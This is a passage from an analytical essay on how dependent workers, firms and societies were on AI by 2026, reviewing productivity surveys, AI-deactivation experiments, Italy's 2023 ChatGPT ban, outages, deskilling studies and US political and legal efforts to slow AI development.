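Differences in workers' backgrounds, occupations, industries and firm sizes account for 55 percent of the gap in AI use between the United States and Europe. When Bick and colleagues also adjusted for whether employers encourage AI use, hardly any gap remained. Workers whose employers encouraged AI or provided the tools were much more likely to use it, but training made no clear difference. Encouragement may not be the cause, however, since employers have more reason to encourage AI where it is already useful.

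Bick and colleagues also used official statistics to compare productivity across industries. Among American industries, each additional 10 percentage points of AI use was associated with 2.9 percentage points of extra productivity growth from 2022 to 2025, relative to the industry's earlier trend. They found a similar link in Europe, but no significant link there from 2015 to 2019, before generative AI. This makes it less likely that the industries now using AI were already growing faster.

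The American link is suspiciously strong, though. If 43 percent of workers save 2.3 percent of all working time, each user saves an average of about 5.3 percent of their own (2.3 ÷ 0.43). Raising the share of workers who use AI by 10 points should then save about 0.5 percent of an industry's working time, less than a fifth of the 2.9-point difference in productivity. AI may help firms in ways workers don't notice as saved time, but much of the extra growth more likely has other causes. Bick and colleagues themselves say the link doesn't establish cause and effect.

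### Where the saved time goes

Saving time raises output only if people use that time to produce more. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, tested this with a survey of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked workers how AI had changed the time each task took and, separately, the amount of work produced, with the amount before AI set at 100.

Workers who had used AI in the past week saved 3.8 percent of their working time on average. They made up 37.4 percent of the workforce, so the total saving was

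0.374 × 3.8% ≈ 1.4%

About half of users saved hardly any time, while a few saved more than 20 percent. Less experienced workers saved more. But users who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008).

Users spent part of the time they saved on breaks and other leisure, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of their time at work. Workers who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even if they produced no more. These benefits would not appear in productivity statistics, and the employer might not notice them.

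Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gains mainly as leisure, but their figures support a weaker claim, because the 1.3-point increase probably accounts for less than half of the 3.8 percent of time saved. The near-zero correlation also doesn't show that output failed to rise, because people can only guess at such numbers, and their errors would hide a real link. The survey does show that a firm cannot assume it will get an extra hour of work for every hour its staff save. If workers in the United States put half of the 2.3 percent of time they save into producing more, output would rise by a little over 1 percent.

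Executives report even smaller gains than workers do. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Of their firms, 69 percent used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Executives could easily miss a 1 percent gain amid normal fluctuations in sales, so their answers are compatible with the small savings that workers report.

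By early 2026, AI was therefore probably raising US output by roughly 1 percent. That is too little to show that most firms need it, but the eventual effect may be larger if AI follows the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology lowers productivity before raising it. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* found this pattern with industrial AI in American factories.

### When a firm can no longer go back

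Whether a firm can manage without AI depends more on what it got rid of, or never built, because it had AI than on how much it gains from AI. Staff are the most obvious example. Suppose a company has 40 people answering customers' questions, then gives the routine questions to AI and dismisses 32 of the staff. If the AI failed, the company would have to recruit and train 32 people to restore the service. If it had moved the 32 to sales instead, it could bring them back within days, unless they had left or forgotten the work.

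Job cuts are therefore a sign of dependence, but firms can also become dependent on AI without cutting jobs. An insurer whose ten clerks handled 1,000 claims a week might use AI to handle 3,000 with the same staff. It would tell the Census Bureau that employment had not changed, yet without AI it could not process two thirds of its claims. More firms may therefore depend on AI than the 2 percent that reported job losses. A better measure would compare a firm's current workload with what its trained staff could do without AI.

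A company can lose its procedures for working without AI even if it keeps its staff. One that lets an agent match invoices to orders may cancel its old accounting software and stop updating the instructions for doing the job by hand. Two years later, an experienced bookkeeper would not know which suppliers send combined bills or who has to approve a late payment. An outsider could ask when staff last did the whole job without AI and how long it took. If nobody can remember, the company probably has no working alternative. Most firms with AI in early 2026 were using it to polish emails or summarise documents, which carries much less of this risk.

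Some products cannot run without AI. A company that sells automatic translation of live phone calls could not provide its service if its model stopped working, because hiring interpreters would cost far more than its customers pay. Many such companies will be new, with no earlier way of working to return to, so AI can be indispensable to them from their first day. Chatterji and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Koning, which found that start-ups built around AI are smaller than comparable firms and have fewer layers of management. Customers of these companies may depend on AI less, because someone who loses an automatic interpreter can often hire a human one.

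## What happens when people lose access to AI?

Taking a technology away is the most direct way to find out whether people need it. Economists have asked Americans to imagine losing AI, researchers have paid people to stop using it, and in 2023 a regulator cut Italy off from ChatGPT for most of a month.

### The price of a month without AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American AI users whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month in return for a payment. Each person got one offer, which the survey picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then looked at how many people refused each amount and fitted a curve, which can be written as

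share who keep AI = 1 ÷ (1 + (offer ÷ median)^b)

The median is the offer that half of users would refuse, and b controls how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. In March 2026 the median was $11.48. The mean, which the researchers calculated from the curve by treating nobody's loss as greater than $500, was $124.50. A value of about 0.41 for b fits both figures and implies these shares:

| Offer for one month | Share who would keep AI |
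|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $500 | 18% |

Losing AI for a month would be a small nuisance to the typical user and a serious loss to a minority. About a quarter of users would accept a dollar to go without it that long, while others would turn down $500. The second group pulls the mean far above the median. In the survey itself, 12 percent refused $500. Even if AI is worth only $500 a month to each of them, they contribute $60 to the mean (0.12 × $500), nearly half of it.

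Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimate the total value to American users by multiplying the mean by the number of users aged 18 to 64 and by 12 months:

$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year

If every user valued AI at the median amount, the total would be about $16 billion. The mean and median had both risen since July 2025, when they were $98 and about $3.40. An update, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. All the growth since March came from new users, because the value per user fell slightly.

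The total may be too high, because the survey probably reached unusually keen users. A quarter of its respondents had a paid subscription, compared with about one in 20 of ChatGPT's users worldwide. Regular users valued AI much more than infrequent ones, so applying the sample's mean to every user inflates the total. The $500 limit, by contrast, lowers it. Respondents also knew the choice was hypothetical, and people often answer such questions differently when real money is at stake.

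Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers ran similar surveys about older online services in 2017 for *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*. The median Facebook user wanted about $38 to leave the site for a month, more than three times what the median AI user wanted in 2026. The median person wanted about $17,500 to give up all search engines for a year and about $8,400 to give up email, compared with $138 for AI if the March monthly median is multiplied by twelve.

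The comparison with search exaggerates the difference, because losing something for a year can be more than 12 times as bad as losing it for a month. Someone who loses AI for a month can put off a difficult spreadsheet until the month is over. Still, this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. By this measure, AI in early 2026 was much easier for the typical user to give up than search or email had been in 2017.

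Workers ask for much more when the question is about their pay. Wham reports that the typical worker who uses AI would want a $2,800 raise to go without it for a year, and that the average is about $5,600. The typical figure is 20 times the $138 above. It covers only people who use AI at work, and a whole year without it, which could explain some of the gap, but the wording may also have encouraged people to think of a pay negotiation. The trade association behind the survey also has an interest in a high number.

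The same workers say AI saves them about six hours a week. That is 288 hours over 48 working weeks, so $2,800 works out to less than $10 for each hour they would lose. Most Americans earn more than that an hour. Either AI saves less time than these workers think, or much of the benefit goes to their employers.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) provides some evidence for the first explanation. In March 2026 the bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without it. A quarter said less than one, and another 31 percent said one to two, so more than half could have made up for the loss by staying late once or twice.

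### Two weeks without AI

People can be wrong about how they would cope without AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). Between May and July 2026, they studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned about half to stop using AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

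The people who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group. The difference was 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness, and it was still present two weeks after the experiment ended. The two-week group also met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Their general mood did not improve.

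Colleagues may not always welcome these questions. In a poll with CNBC, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that one in four workers who use AI had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them.

Giving up AI had no detectable effect on how long people worked. The estimate was a fall of 0.045 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.1, so a large increase in working hours is unlikely. But the experiment did not measure output, and many employees work fixed hours however much they get done. An employee on fixed hours who wrote three reports a week without AI, instead of the usual four, would have reported the same working time.

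The researchers also excluded anyone who would not stop using AI for $40 a week. That is about $173 a month, well above the mean value of AI in the survey by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues. The experiment therefore left out the people who would lose the most, who account for much of the $172 billion. Participants could also choose a convenient time, and an engineer with an important deadline would probably have declined.

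Among participants in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 19 percent broke the rules by using AI at least once. This weakens the measured effects, because the comparison includes them. Another difficulty is that about 14 percent of the two-week group and 26 percent of the one-day group did not complete the final survey. The rate may have been lower in the two-week group because its participants were paid $80, while those in the one-day group were paid less than $6.

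Despite these weaknesses, the main result still holds for ordinary users. Many people who used ChatGPT every day could do without AI for two weeks, for a payment they accepted, and their social lives improved slightly as a result.

### Ten heavy users

A much smaller study from KAIST, a South Korean university, followed the kind of users the larger experiment was likely to miss. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited frequent users using a questionnaire on dependence. Ten people completed the study, including six students, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. They gave up chatbots for four working days, recorded each urge to use one in a diary, and then gave an interview.

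Without AI, some participants postponed tasks until the study was over or dropped them. Others lowered their standards. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor, decided that they didn't need to be perfect. The English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime because finding teaching materials took so much longer. Several participants found ordinary web searches unexpectedly tiring.

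Participants could have asked other people for help but often preferred not to. One feared looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions that a quick search would answer. Two who did ask found people more helpful than AI. This partly agrees with the American experiment, in which many people saw more of other people once they stopped using AI.

All ten said that chatbots had held back their skills. The junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug" because he had got used to copying code back and forth without fully understanding it. An undergraduate said she would not have joined the study in a week when she had a coding assignment. As in the American experiment, people stayed away when they most needed AI.

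Participants also felt they had no real choice about using chatbots, because everyone around them used them and anyone who didn't was at a competitive disadvantage. A professor had told one student to use AI for his paperwork. Such pressure can make it hard for an individual to give up AI, even if a whole laboratory could stop using it without much harm.

Participants also wrote in their diaries that they understood their work better without AI and felt that it belonged to them. Ten people selected for heavy use cannot show how common any of these reactions are. But their diaries do show that people can keep to their usual hours without AI by doing less work or doing it worse, which a count of working hours would miss.

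### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns, and lifted the ban in late April. Individual Italians didn't choose to lose access, so studying the ban avoids the problem that only willing people join experiments. Two groups of researchers compared programmers in Italy and nearby countries using public records from GitHub, where developers store and share code, and reached different conclusions.

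Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the first four after it began. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, except that the share of Italian users closing an issue (a bug report or request for changes) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4 percent. Less experienced programmers produced slightly more work after the ban, and project owners accepted more of it. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners answers whose faults they could not recognise, or that it had distracted them.

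In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole ban. They found that the ban reduced contributions, such as new projects and changes to code, by 6.4 percent. Contributions from the newest quarter of users fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. Contributions from more experienced users did not fall significantly.

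| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period of ban studied | First 4 working days | All 4 weeks |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Overall output | No significant change | Down 6.4% |
| Less experienced users | Up about 8% | Down 15.2% |
| "Less experienced" means | Newest half of accounts | Newest quarter of accounts |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the different lengths of the studies, since software projects take weeks. But their own weekly results fit this explanation poorly. They found a fall of 7.9 percent in the first week and no significant fall in the second or third, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found no fall in the first week. The choice of comparison countries and how output was measured probably matter more. Kreitmeir and Raschky mostly recorded whether someone did any work of a given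 kind on a given day, so a programmer who made two changes instead of ten would look just as productive.

The studies disagree about which AI tools Italians could still use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians still had Claude and Google's Bard, both launched a few weeks earlier. Bonabi and colleagues reply that neither was available in Europe at the time, and that Bard was released there in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Their account is more convincing because it gives these specific dates. Programmers could still pay for GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code, and searches for software to get round the ban jumped. Both would make the ban look less harmful than a complete loss of AI.

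Even the larger estimate, a loss of 6.4 percent, is far smaller than we would expect if programmers could not work without ChatGPT. But the ban began only four months after ChatGPT's release, when programmers still had nearly all their earlier skills and habits. The chatbot also could not yet test and correct its own programs, as coding agents do in 2026. A ban on every coding agent today would be a much harsher test, and Italy's result from 2023 is weak evidence of how it would turn out.

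### One supplier withdraws its best models

In June 2026, Anthropic turned off two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers to comply with a US government order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic had launched both models that same week, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

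Anthropic's other models kept running, including Claude Opus 4.8, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. OpenAI, Google and other companies were still selling theirs, so most customers could go back to what they had been using a week earlier. Nobody had had time to dismiss staff or abandon old procedures because of Fable 5. The withdrawal tested only how well customers could manage without one supplier's newest products, so it provides almost no evidence of how they would manage without AI.

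Some customers still objected strongly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Adobe, Google and Zoom, wrote to the government within two days asking it to lift the ban. They wanted the best available models for finding flaws in their software before attackers did. Unlike an accountant who uses AI to summarise invoices, a security team has opponents, and falling slightly behind them can do serious harm. The second-best model may therefore be a poor substitute, even if it would have seemed astonishing a year earlier.

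The episode is a better guide to how quickly a supplier can disappear. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government published neither the order nor its reasons. It had often sent private letters of this kind to companies exporting chips, but had never applied one so broadly. A hospital that had built an important service on one of these models would have learned of the problem when the service stopped, with no time to test a replacement.

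### The outage of September 3, 2026

A technical fault can cut off access to several AI suppliers at once. On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok had overlapping outages that affected some users. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, calls it unusual for all three to go down together.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool for about 34 minutes, and that another period of errors followed. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem for its outage, which ended at 9:16 a.m. Pacific time. Some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" affected. No public evidence established that the three failures had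 a common cause.

Short failures are fairly common. *Is ChatGPT down?*, a page on the tracking site Outage.Report, had recorded 22 ChatGPT incidents in the previous 12 months. They lasted about an hour each on average and 22.5 hours in total, or 0.26 percent of the year. Most office workers can spend an hour on something else, so their tolerance of these failures is weak evidence that they could manage without AI for a month.

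An hour without AI matters much more to a company that uses it to answer customers' calls, particularly if the company's backup fails too. On September 3, a firm that kept Anthropic's models as a backup for OpenAI's could have lost both.

### Lost skills

The people in all these tests had mostly learned to work before they had AI. How badly losing access later would hurt them depends on whether they keep the skills they learned then.

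The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

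Before the doctors had AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a fall of about a fifth. If adenomas were equally common in both groups, the doctors missed them in about six more patients per hundred.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so a change in their workload or patients could explain some of the fall. It is also surprising that doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies would lose their skill in three months. They may instead have started to wait for the computer to point things out, and looked less carefully when it was off. That habit might be quicker to correct than a lost skill, but it would be just as dangerous to a patient if the system failed.

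Experiments with learners provide firmer evidence of cause and effect. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues let Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse when they later took an exam without it. This closely fits the definition of dependence, because losing the chatbot left them worse off than if they had never had it. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm.

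Adults learning a new skill show a similar pattern. In Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50 percent on a later quiz, compared with 67 percent for those who could not. Participants who asked the AI to explain things learned more than those who just had it write the code.

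The Italian ban may provide evidence on the other side. Bonabi and colleagues report that programmers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4 percent during the ban, although the result is only marginally significant. They interpret this as a loss of learning, which would mean that ChatGPT had been helping people gain skills. But someone can use a new language with ChatGPT and still be unable to write it alone. To test whether the programmers had gained skills, the study would have needed to observe the same people working in the new language after they lost the chatbot.

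Workers disagree about whether AI harms their skills. SurveyMonkey concludes from its poll that workers who use AI feel more confident and show no signs of relying on it too much, but all ten of the heavy users in Korea thought it had held back their skills. Tests of how people work without AI, like the one in Poland, are better evidence than workers' opinions.

These studies also suggest that the damage is avoidable. A student can get hints instead of answers, and a programmer can ask for an explanation. Hospitals could schedule some examinations without AI and track how many growths doctors find. But these precautions take time, so it is tempting to skip them when AI is working well.

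### Why a short absence is a poor test of a long one

People who stop using AI for two weeks can postpone the work that is hardest without it. Putting off five hours of work may do no harm once, but doing so every fortnight for a year would create a backlog of 130 hours. People can also get help from others who still have AI, which they couldn't do if everyone lost it at once. In the American experiment, a participant who asked a colleague for help may have received an answer from ChatGPT.

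Firms are also in a better position today than they may be later, because most of their experienced staff learned the job without AI. Take a company with 100 such people, where a tenth of the staff leave each year and the replacements have only ever done the work with AI. If nobody forgets anything, the number of people who can do the job unaided after ten years is

100 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35

A test in the first year would show 90 capable people, which would suggest that the company could easily manage without AI. The same test ten years later could show that the company had lost most of that ability, even though no individual had become less skilled.

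A long absence would also give people time to retrain and adapt. Someone who struggled through the first week might be nearly as fast as before by the third month. If skills come back quickly, short tests can exaggerate the harm of a permanent loss. They are most misleading about jobs like medicine, where training takes years and few patients can wait that long.

A company can find out which kind of job it has by having some staff work without AI for a few weeks each year, including people who joined after AI was introduced. If these newer staff take much longer each year to match colleagues who were there before AI, the company is becoming dependent on it, even if its AI is running smoothly.

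## Could people and governments still choose to do without AI?

A company may have to use AI even if its staff can still work without it. If its rivals use AI to answer customers within a minute, it will lose business by taking an hour, even if an hour was normal a few years ago. A technology becomes compulsory when those who refuse it alone lose too much, whether or not everyone could manage by giving it up together. Commuters in a suburb without buses have to own cars, for example, though the suburb could have run buses.

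The Korean student whose professor told him to use AI for paperwork was in this position. If AI becomes compulsory in this way, people can escape it only by acting together, through agreements, laws or courts.

### Two firms that automate

Suppose two firms sell similar software subscriptions, and each makes a profit of $10 million a year. Each has a team that costs $5 million, and AI could do the team's work for $4 million, saving the firm $1 million. But dismissed workers have less to spend, and each firm's layoffs cost the two firms $1.2 million in sales, split equally between them. A software firm's costs hardly fall when it loses subscribers, so the lost sales reduce profit by about the same amount.

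| Profits in $ millions | B keeps its team | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its team | A 10.0, B 10.0 | A 9.4, B 10.4 |
| A automates | A 10.4, B 9.4 | A 9.8, B 9.8 |

A and B each make $0.4 million more by automating, whatever the other does. Both therefore automate, in what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, and each ends up with $0.2 million less than if neither had.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) builds a formal model of this kind, in which automation leaves owners as well as workers worse off. More competitors make the problem worse. If the lost sales fall equally on every firm, a firm gains by automating when

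saving > lost sales ÷ number of firms

but the firms lose as a group whenever the saving is smaller than the lost sales. With ten firms, each would bear only $0.12 million of the damage from its own layoffs. The paper concludes that retraining and income support would not slow the race and that only a tax on automation would. In the two-firm example, any tax above $0.4 million on a firm that automates would be enough.

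The owners lose in this example only because AI is just slightly cheaper than people. If AI did the team's work for $1 million, each firm would save $4 million and make $12.8 million after both had automated (10 + 4 − 1.2). The owners would then be better off, although the workers would still be worse off. The paper's model also has only one industry and one period, whereas real workers can find jobs elsewhere and owners spend their extra profits. Few firms can have been in this trap by early 2026, when only 2 percent of American firms said AI had reduced their employment.

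A more common pressure on firms is the fear that a rival will use AI to cut its prices. Here too, both firms may end up with lower profits, but their customers pay less, so the public might not want to protect the firms from this competition.

AI developers describe a similar pressure on themselves. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the office of Senator Bernie Sanders cites statements from early 2026 by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei favoured trying to slow down on a similar condition. If they meant it, neither would want to break an agreement that everyone else was keeping. Their problem would then be easier to solve than that of the two firms, and they would need reliable inspections more than penalties.

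A private agreement carries legal risks, however. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A government-imposed pause on all four companies would avoid that problem.

### Keyboards and early leads

Past choices can also make a technology hard to abandon. Economists call this path dependence, because the outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on which option is best today. In 1985, Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Typewriter makers adopted it in the 1870s, typists learned it, and offices bought the machines that typists knew. David argued that this kept QWERTY in use even though the Dvorak layout of the 1930s was faster.

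The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how an early lead can decide such a contest when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Take a translation agency that prefers to work without AI. It rates that method at 10 and AI at 8. Either method gains 0.1 for every other agency that uses it, because shared methods make it easier to find software and trained staff. The agency will choose AI when

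8 + 0.1 × agencies with AI > 10 + 0.1 × agencies without AI

which happens once AI is ahead by more than 20 agencies. From then on, even agencies that would rather work without AI choose it, and its lead keeps growing. If more of the first agencies had happened to dislike AI, the same process could have locked it out.

The main objection is that people do replace bad standards. In their 1990 article "The Fable of the Keys", the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor. Much of it came from a wartime US Navy test in which Dvorak himself seems to have been involved, and a government test in 1956 found that retraining typists was not worth the cost. They also pointed out that the worse a standard is, the more money somebody can make by replacing it. DVDs displaced videotapes even though people had millions of video recorders at home.

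This objection works well against the idea that customers are stuck with a particular AI product, since businesses can move billions of dollars from one provider to another within a month. It is weaker against the idea that society could get stuck with AI itself. People usually abandon a bad standard because a company sells them something better. A society that regretted AI would have to go back to older ways of working, and few companies would profit from helping it do so.

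### Institutions that need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a more serious way people could lose this choice. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and firms have needed workers and customers. This gives people influence beyond their votes, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate. If AI takes over most of this work, institutions could keep running while responding less to what people want.

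People could lose the choice to do without AI gradually, through steps that may each look sensible at the time, such as a ministry automating its paperwork or a firm replacing its call centre. This would not require an AI system to rebel or any single dramatic advance. When people lose influence in one area, it also becomes harder to keep in another. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits lobbying for laws that suit it. By the time people wanted to reverse the process, they might no longer be able to.

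Governments already serve many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do well in most democracies, largely because they vote. Norway's government earns so much from oil and gas that it depends less on its citizens' taxes than most governments do, yet it provides generous services. People can evidently keep their political rights after losing some economic influence. But Norway still needs its people to run hospitals and police the streets, and its democracy was well established before it found oil. Some other oil states, which started with weaker institutions, have treated their citizens much worse. No country has yet tested whether voting rights would last if hardly anybody's work were needed.

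*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which could fail because chips, power and money may all limit the growth of compute. Institutions still need people almost as much as they did before ChatGPT. In early 2026 AI saved about 2 percent of American working time, which would hardly weaken a strike. The gradual scenarios are therefore a reason to protect people's political rights early, rather than evidence that people have already lost their influence.

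### Public distrust

Many people would like AI to slow down. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 63 percent of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. Forty percent expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 percent a positive one. As for the effect on their own lives, 31 percent expected it to be negative and 23 percent positive. Seventy-one percent thought AI would make their personal information less secure.

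Adults under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group, but they are also the most pessimistic, with 48 percent expecting harm to society. Some may feel they have to use AI to keep up with other people. Others probably enjoy using it but worry about what governments, employers or criminals will do with it. Thirty percent of all adults said chatbots help their productivity, and only 5 percent said chatbots hurt it. Many people who want slower progress would probably object to losing the tools they already have.

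People who want restrictions may not trust the government to set them. Sixty-seven percent of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent said the same about companies developing it responsibly. Between 2024 and 2026, lack of confidence in the government rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that time, so some of this distrust is probably about who is in office.

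### Votes against data centres

Opposition has had its clearest success against data centres. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict them, and only one town voted in favour of data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) links the results to anger about utility bills and pollution.

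The issue also helped candidates for higher office. Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) reports that Democrats who had promised to rein in data centres won congressional and governors' races. One was Gina Hinojosa, the next governor of Texas, who had called for a moratorium until the state legislature could meet. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming Texas senator James Talarico wants to end a data-centre tax break projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion.

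Local governments have acted too. Hunter (2026) reports in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* that researchers had found more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states by early November. They counted 73 new ones in June but only 28 in September. Most commonly, a moratorium lasts one year, which is a serious delay for a project that might otherwise take less than two years. The United States has almost 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so fewer than 1 percent have a moratorium, but these are probably places where developers particularly want to build. Some developers will move to another county.

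Most of these objections concern electricity bills, pollution and tax breaks rather than AI itself. A developer that paid for its own power supply could answer many of them. People can also vote against a data centre and still use ChatGPT without contradicting themselves.

A federal bill would go much further. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* also covers "upgrading" new AI projects. Existing data centres could keep running, so people would keep the AI they have, but they would face higher prices or tighter limits if demand kept growing.

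### A proposed ban and a lawsuit

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. The bill would ban such systems permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years.

The superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders would also pause work on less powerful systems. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and would last until a new federal department had staff and rules. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 passed that threshold in 2023. After the pause, companies building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

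The bill might also reach AI that people already use. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models already have. Reason opposes the bill, but its reading is based on the bill's wording and the sponsors' description of current models. Sanders and Casar's summary suggests a milder approach, in which the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from existing systems.

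The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won control in November, but unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could veto a new version. Casar now also wants a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it.

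Opponents of AI development have also gone to court. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under a California law against unfair business practices. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint also objects to the deployment of systems that hack other computers or can escape their developers' control, so a broad ruling might affect some current models. No court had ruled on the case by mid-November.

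Florida made a narrower request in September, when it asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI said at the time that it had paused training its most capable models. The pause did not affect existing products and ended on October 1.

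These measures would have very different effects:

| Measure | New models | New data centres | AI already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local moratoriums | Slower, if computing power runs short | Halts them locally, usually for a year | Continues |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Slower | Halts them nationwide | Continues, perhaps at higher prices |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pauses the largest and bans superintelligence | No direct limit | Could become illegal if it has a listed trait |
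| Nonprofits' lawsuit | Halts them at five companies | No direct limit | Probably continues |
| Florida's request | OpenAI would need outside oversight | No direct limit | Continues |

Even if the local moratoriums spread and the nonprofits won their case, most Americans could keep using the AI they have now. People could therefore come to depend on current systems while governments prevented better ones.

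### How the world gave up CFCs

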